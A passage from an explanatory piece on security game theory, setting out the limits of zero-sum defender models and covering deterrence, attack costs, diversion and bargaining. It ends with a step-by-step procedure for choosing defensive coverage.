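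Some of the pessimistic defender's poorer performance may come from the training method. She settled early on a strategy that limited her losses and stopped looking for one that would win, and longer training made her worse. A pessimistic defender who could calculate the true worst-case strategy might do better. The experiment also doesn't show how much worse a defender does by assuming that an attacker is more hostile than he is, since both attackers had the same objective.

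### Defences that a zero-sum model leaves out

The methods above assume that an attack will happen. The best defence is often to deter the attacker, but a zero-sum model can't give deterrence any value. Suppose both sides get 0 if there is no attack. In a zero-sum game, the attacker stays away only if he expects to lose by attacking, and the defender would gain whatever he lost. Deterring him would therefore deprive her of that expected gain.

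Real defenders do want to deter attacks, and this can reverse the ranking of their options. In the three-target game, suppose that the attacker loses 1 on each attempt and values the targets at 2, 3 and 4. Under maximin coverage, his expected gain from attacking target 3 is 24/13, which exceeds that loss, so he attacks and the defender loses 12/13. Her minimax coverage of 7/13, 9/13 and 10/13 has a weaker guarantee, but it limits his expected gain to 12/13 on every target, so he stays away and she loses nothing.

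The defender can also raise the attacker's costs, which matter greatly to mass attackers, as their reliance on old exploits shows. In *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* (Park and Dagher, 2025), an attacker uses an exploit only if its chance of success times the value of the machine is at least its cost. If an exploit works 30% of the time on a machine worth 10, he will pay up to 3 for it. If the defender cuts its chance of success to 10%, he will pay at most 1.

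*Designing the Game to Play* (2018) studies a defender who can use a budget to change the attacker's rewards and penalties as well as choose her coverage. The best changes depend on the form of the budget. If each target has its own limit, her task reduces to the usual coverage problem. She should make the attacker's reward as high as the limit allows at the target she wants him to attack, because she can then guard that target more heavily without driving him elsewhere. If she can change only a limited number of payoffs, she also has to decide which targets' payoffs to change.

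*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* gives a way to judge how much attack costs matter. It assumes that protecting a target always helps the defender k times as much as it hurts the attacker. For each target, the defender's payoff plus k times the attacker's is therefore the same whether or not she detects the attack. In a weighted zero-sum game, this sum is 0 for every target. If attack costs are the only departure from such a game, the sum for each target is −k times the cost of attacking it.

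Each of his possible plans has a total, which is the sum of the constants for the targets he attacks. The paper proves that her payoffs in the Stackelberg and Nash equilibria can't differ by more than the gap between the highest and lowest totals. For example, suppose k is 1 and attacking two targets lowers his payoff by 0.2 and 0.3. The totals run from −0.5, if he attacks both, to 0, if he attacks neither, so her two payoffs differ by at most 0.5. If she doesn't mind a difference of that size, she needn't worry much about whether he can watch her patrols. The bound doesn't apply when he values the three targets at 2, 3 and 4, because k would have to be 2 at target 1 and 1/2 at target 3.

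An attacker who has other possible victims behaves like one with high costs. If he can earn 1 by attacking another company, he will leave the defender alone unless one of her targets would earn him more. Diverting him is good for her and no worse for him, but it harms the other company. A regulator responsible for both companies should count that harm, and may prefer defences that make attacks less profitable everywhere.

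Bargaining is also impossible in a zero-sum model, since any deal that the attacker would accept makes the defender worse off. In the earlier ransom example, however, the company could gain from paying up to $1.4 million for the key to its files. If better backups cut the cost of rebuilding without the key by $0.9 million, the most it would pay falls to $0.5 million. Backups therefore reduce both the damage and the gang's reason to attack, even if they don't help keep the gang out.

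### A procedure for the defender

1. Estimate the loss from a successful attack on each target, using the highest plausible figure where the loss is uncertain. Compute the maximin coverage and the loss it guarantees.
2. List what the attacker might want and what else he could do, including staying away, attacking someone else or making a deal. If cheap measures would make attacks unprofitable, start with those.
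3. For each possible objective, work out how much better than maximin the best coverage would be. If the saving over the expected number of attacks is small, use maximin.
4. Otherwise, choose a method that fits the evidence: payoff ranges if there are rough estimates, minimax regret if there is a list of objectives without reliable odds, and probabilities if records from similar organisations supply the odds. Give little weight to behaviour that looks zero-sum if the attacker could gain by faking it.
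5. Leave a margin for mistakes, so that the plan doesn't depend on how the attacker breaks a tie. A quantal model with a moderate λ is one way to set it.
6. Test the plan against a wide range of attackers before using it. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* (2019) suggests varying both the attacker's payoffs and his beliefs, computing the defender's regret in each case, and setting a limit on the regret she will accept. She should also check the highest loss the plan allows if he wants something that isn't on the list. If either figure is too high, she should move the coverage back towards maximin.
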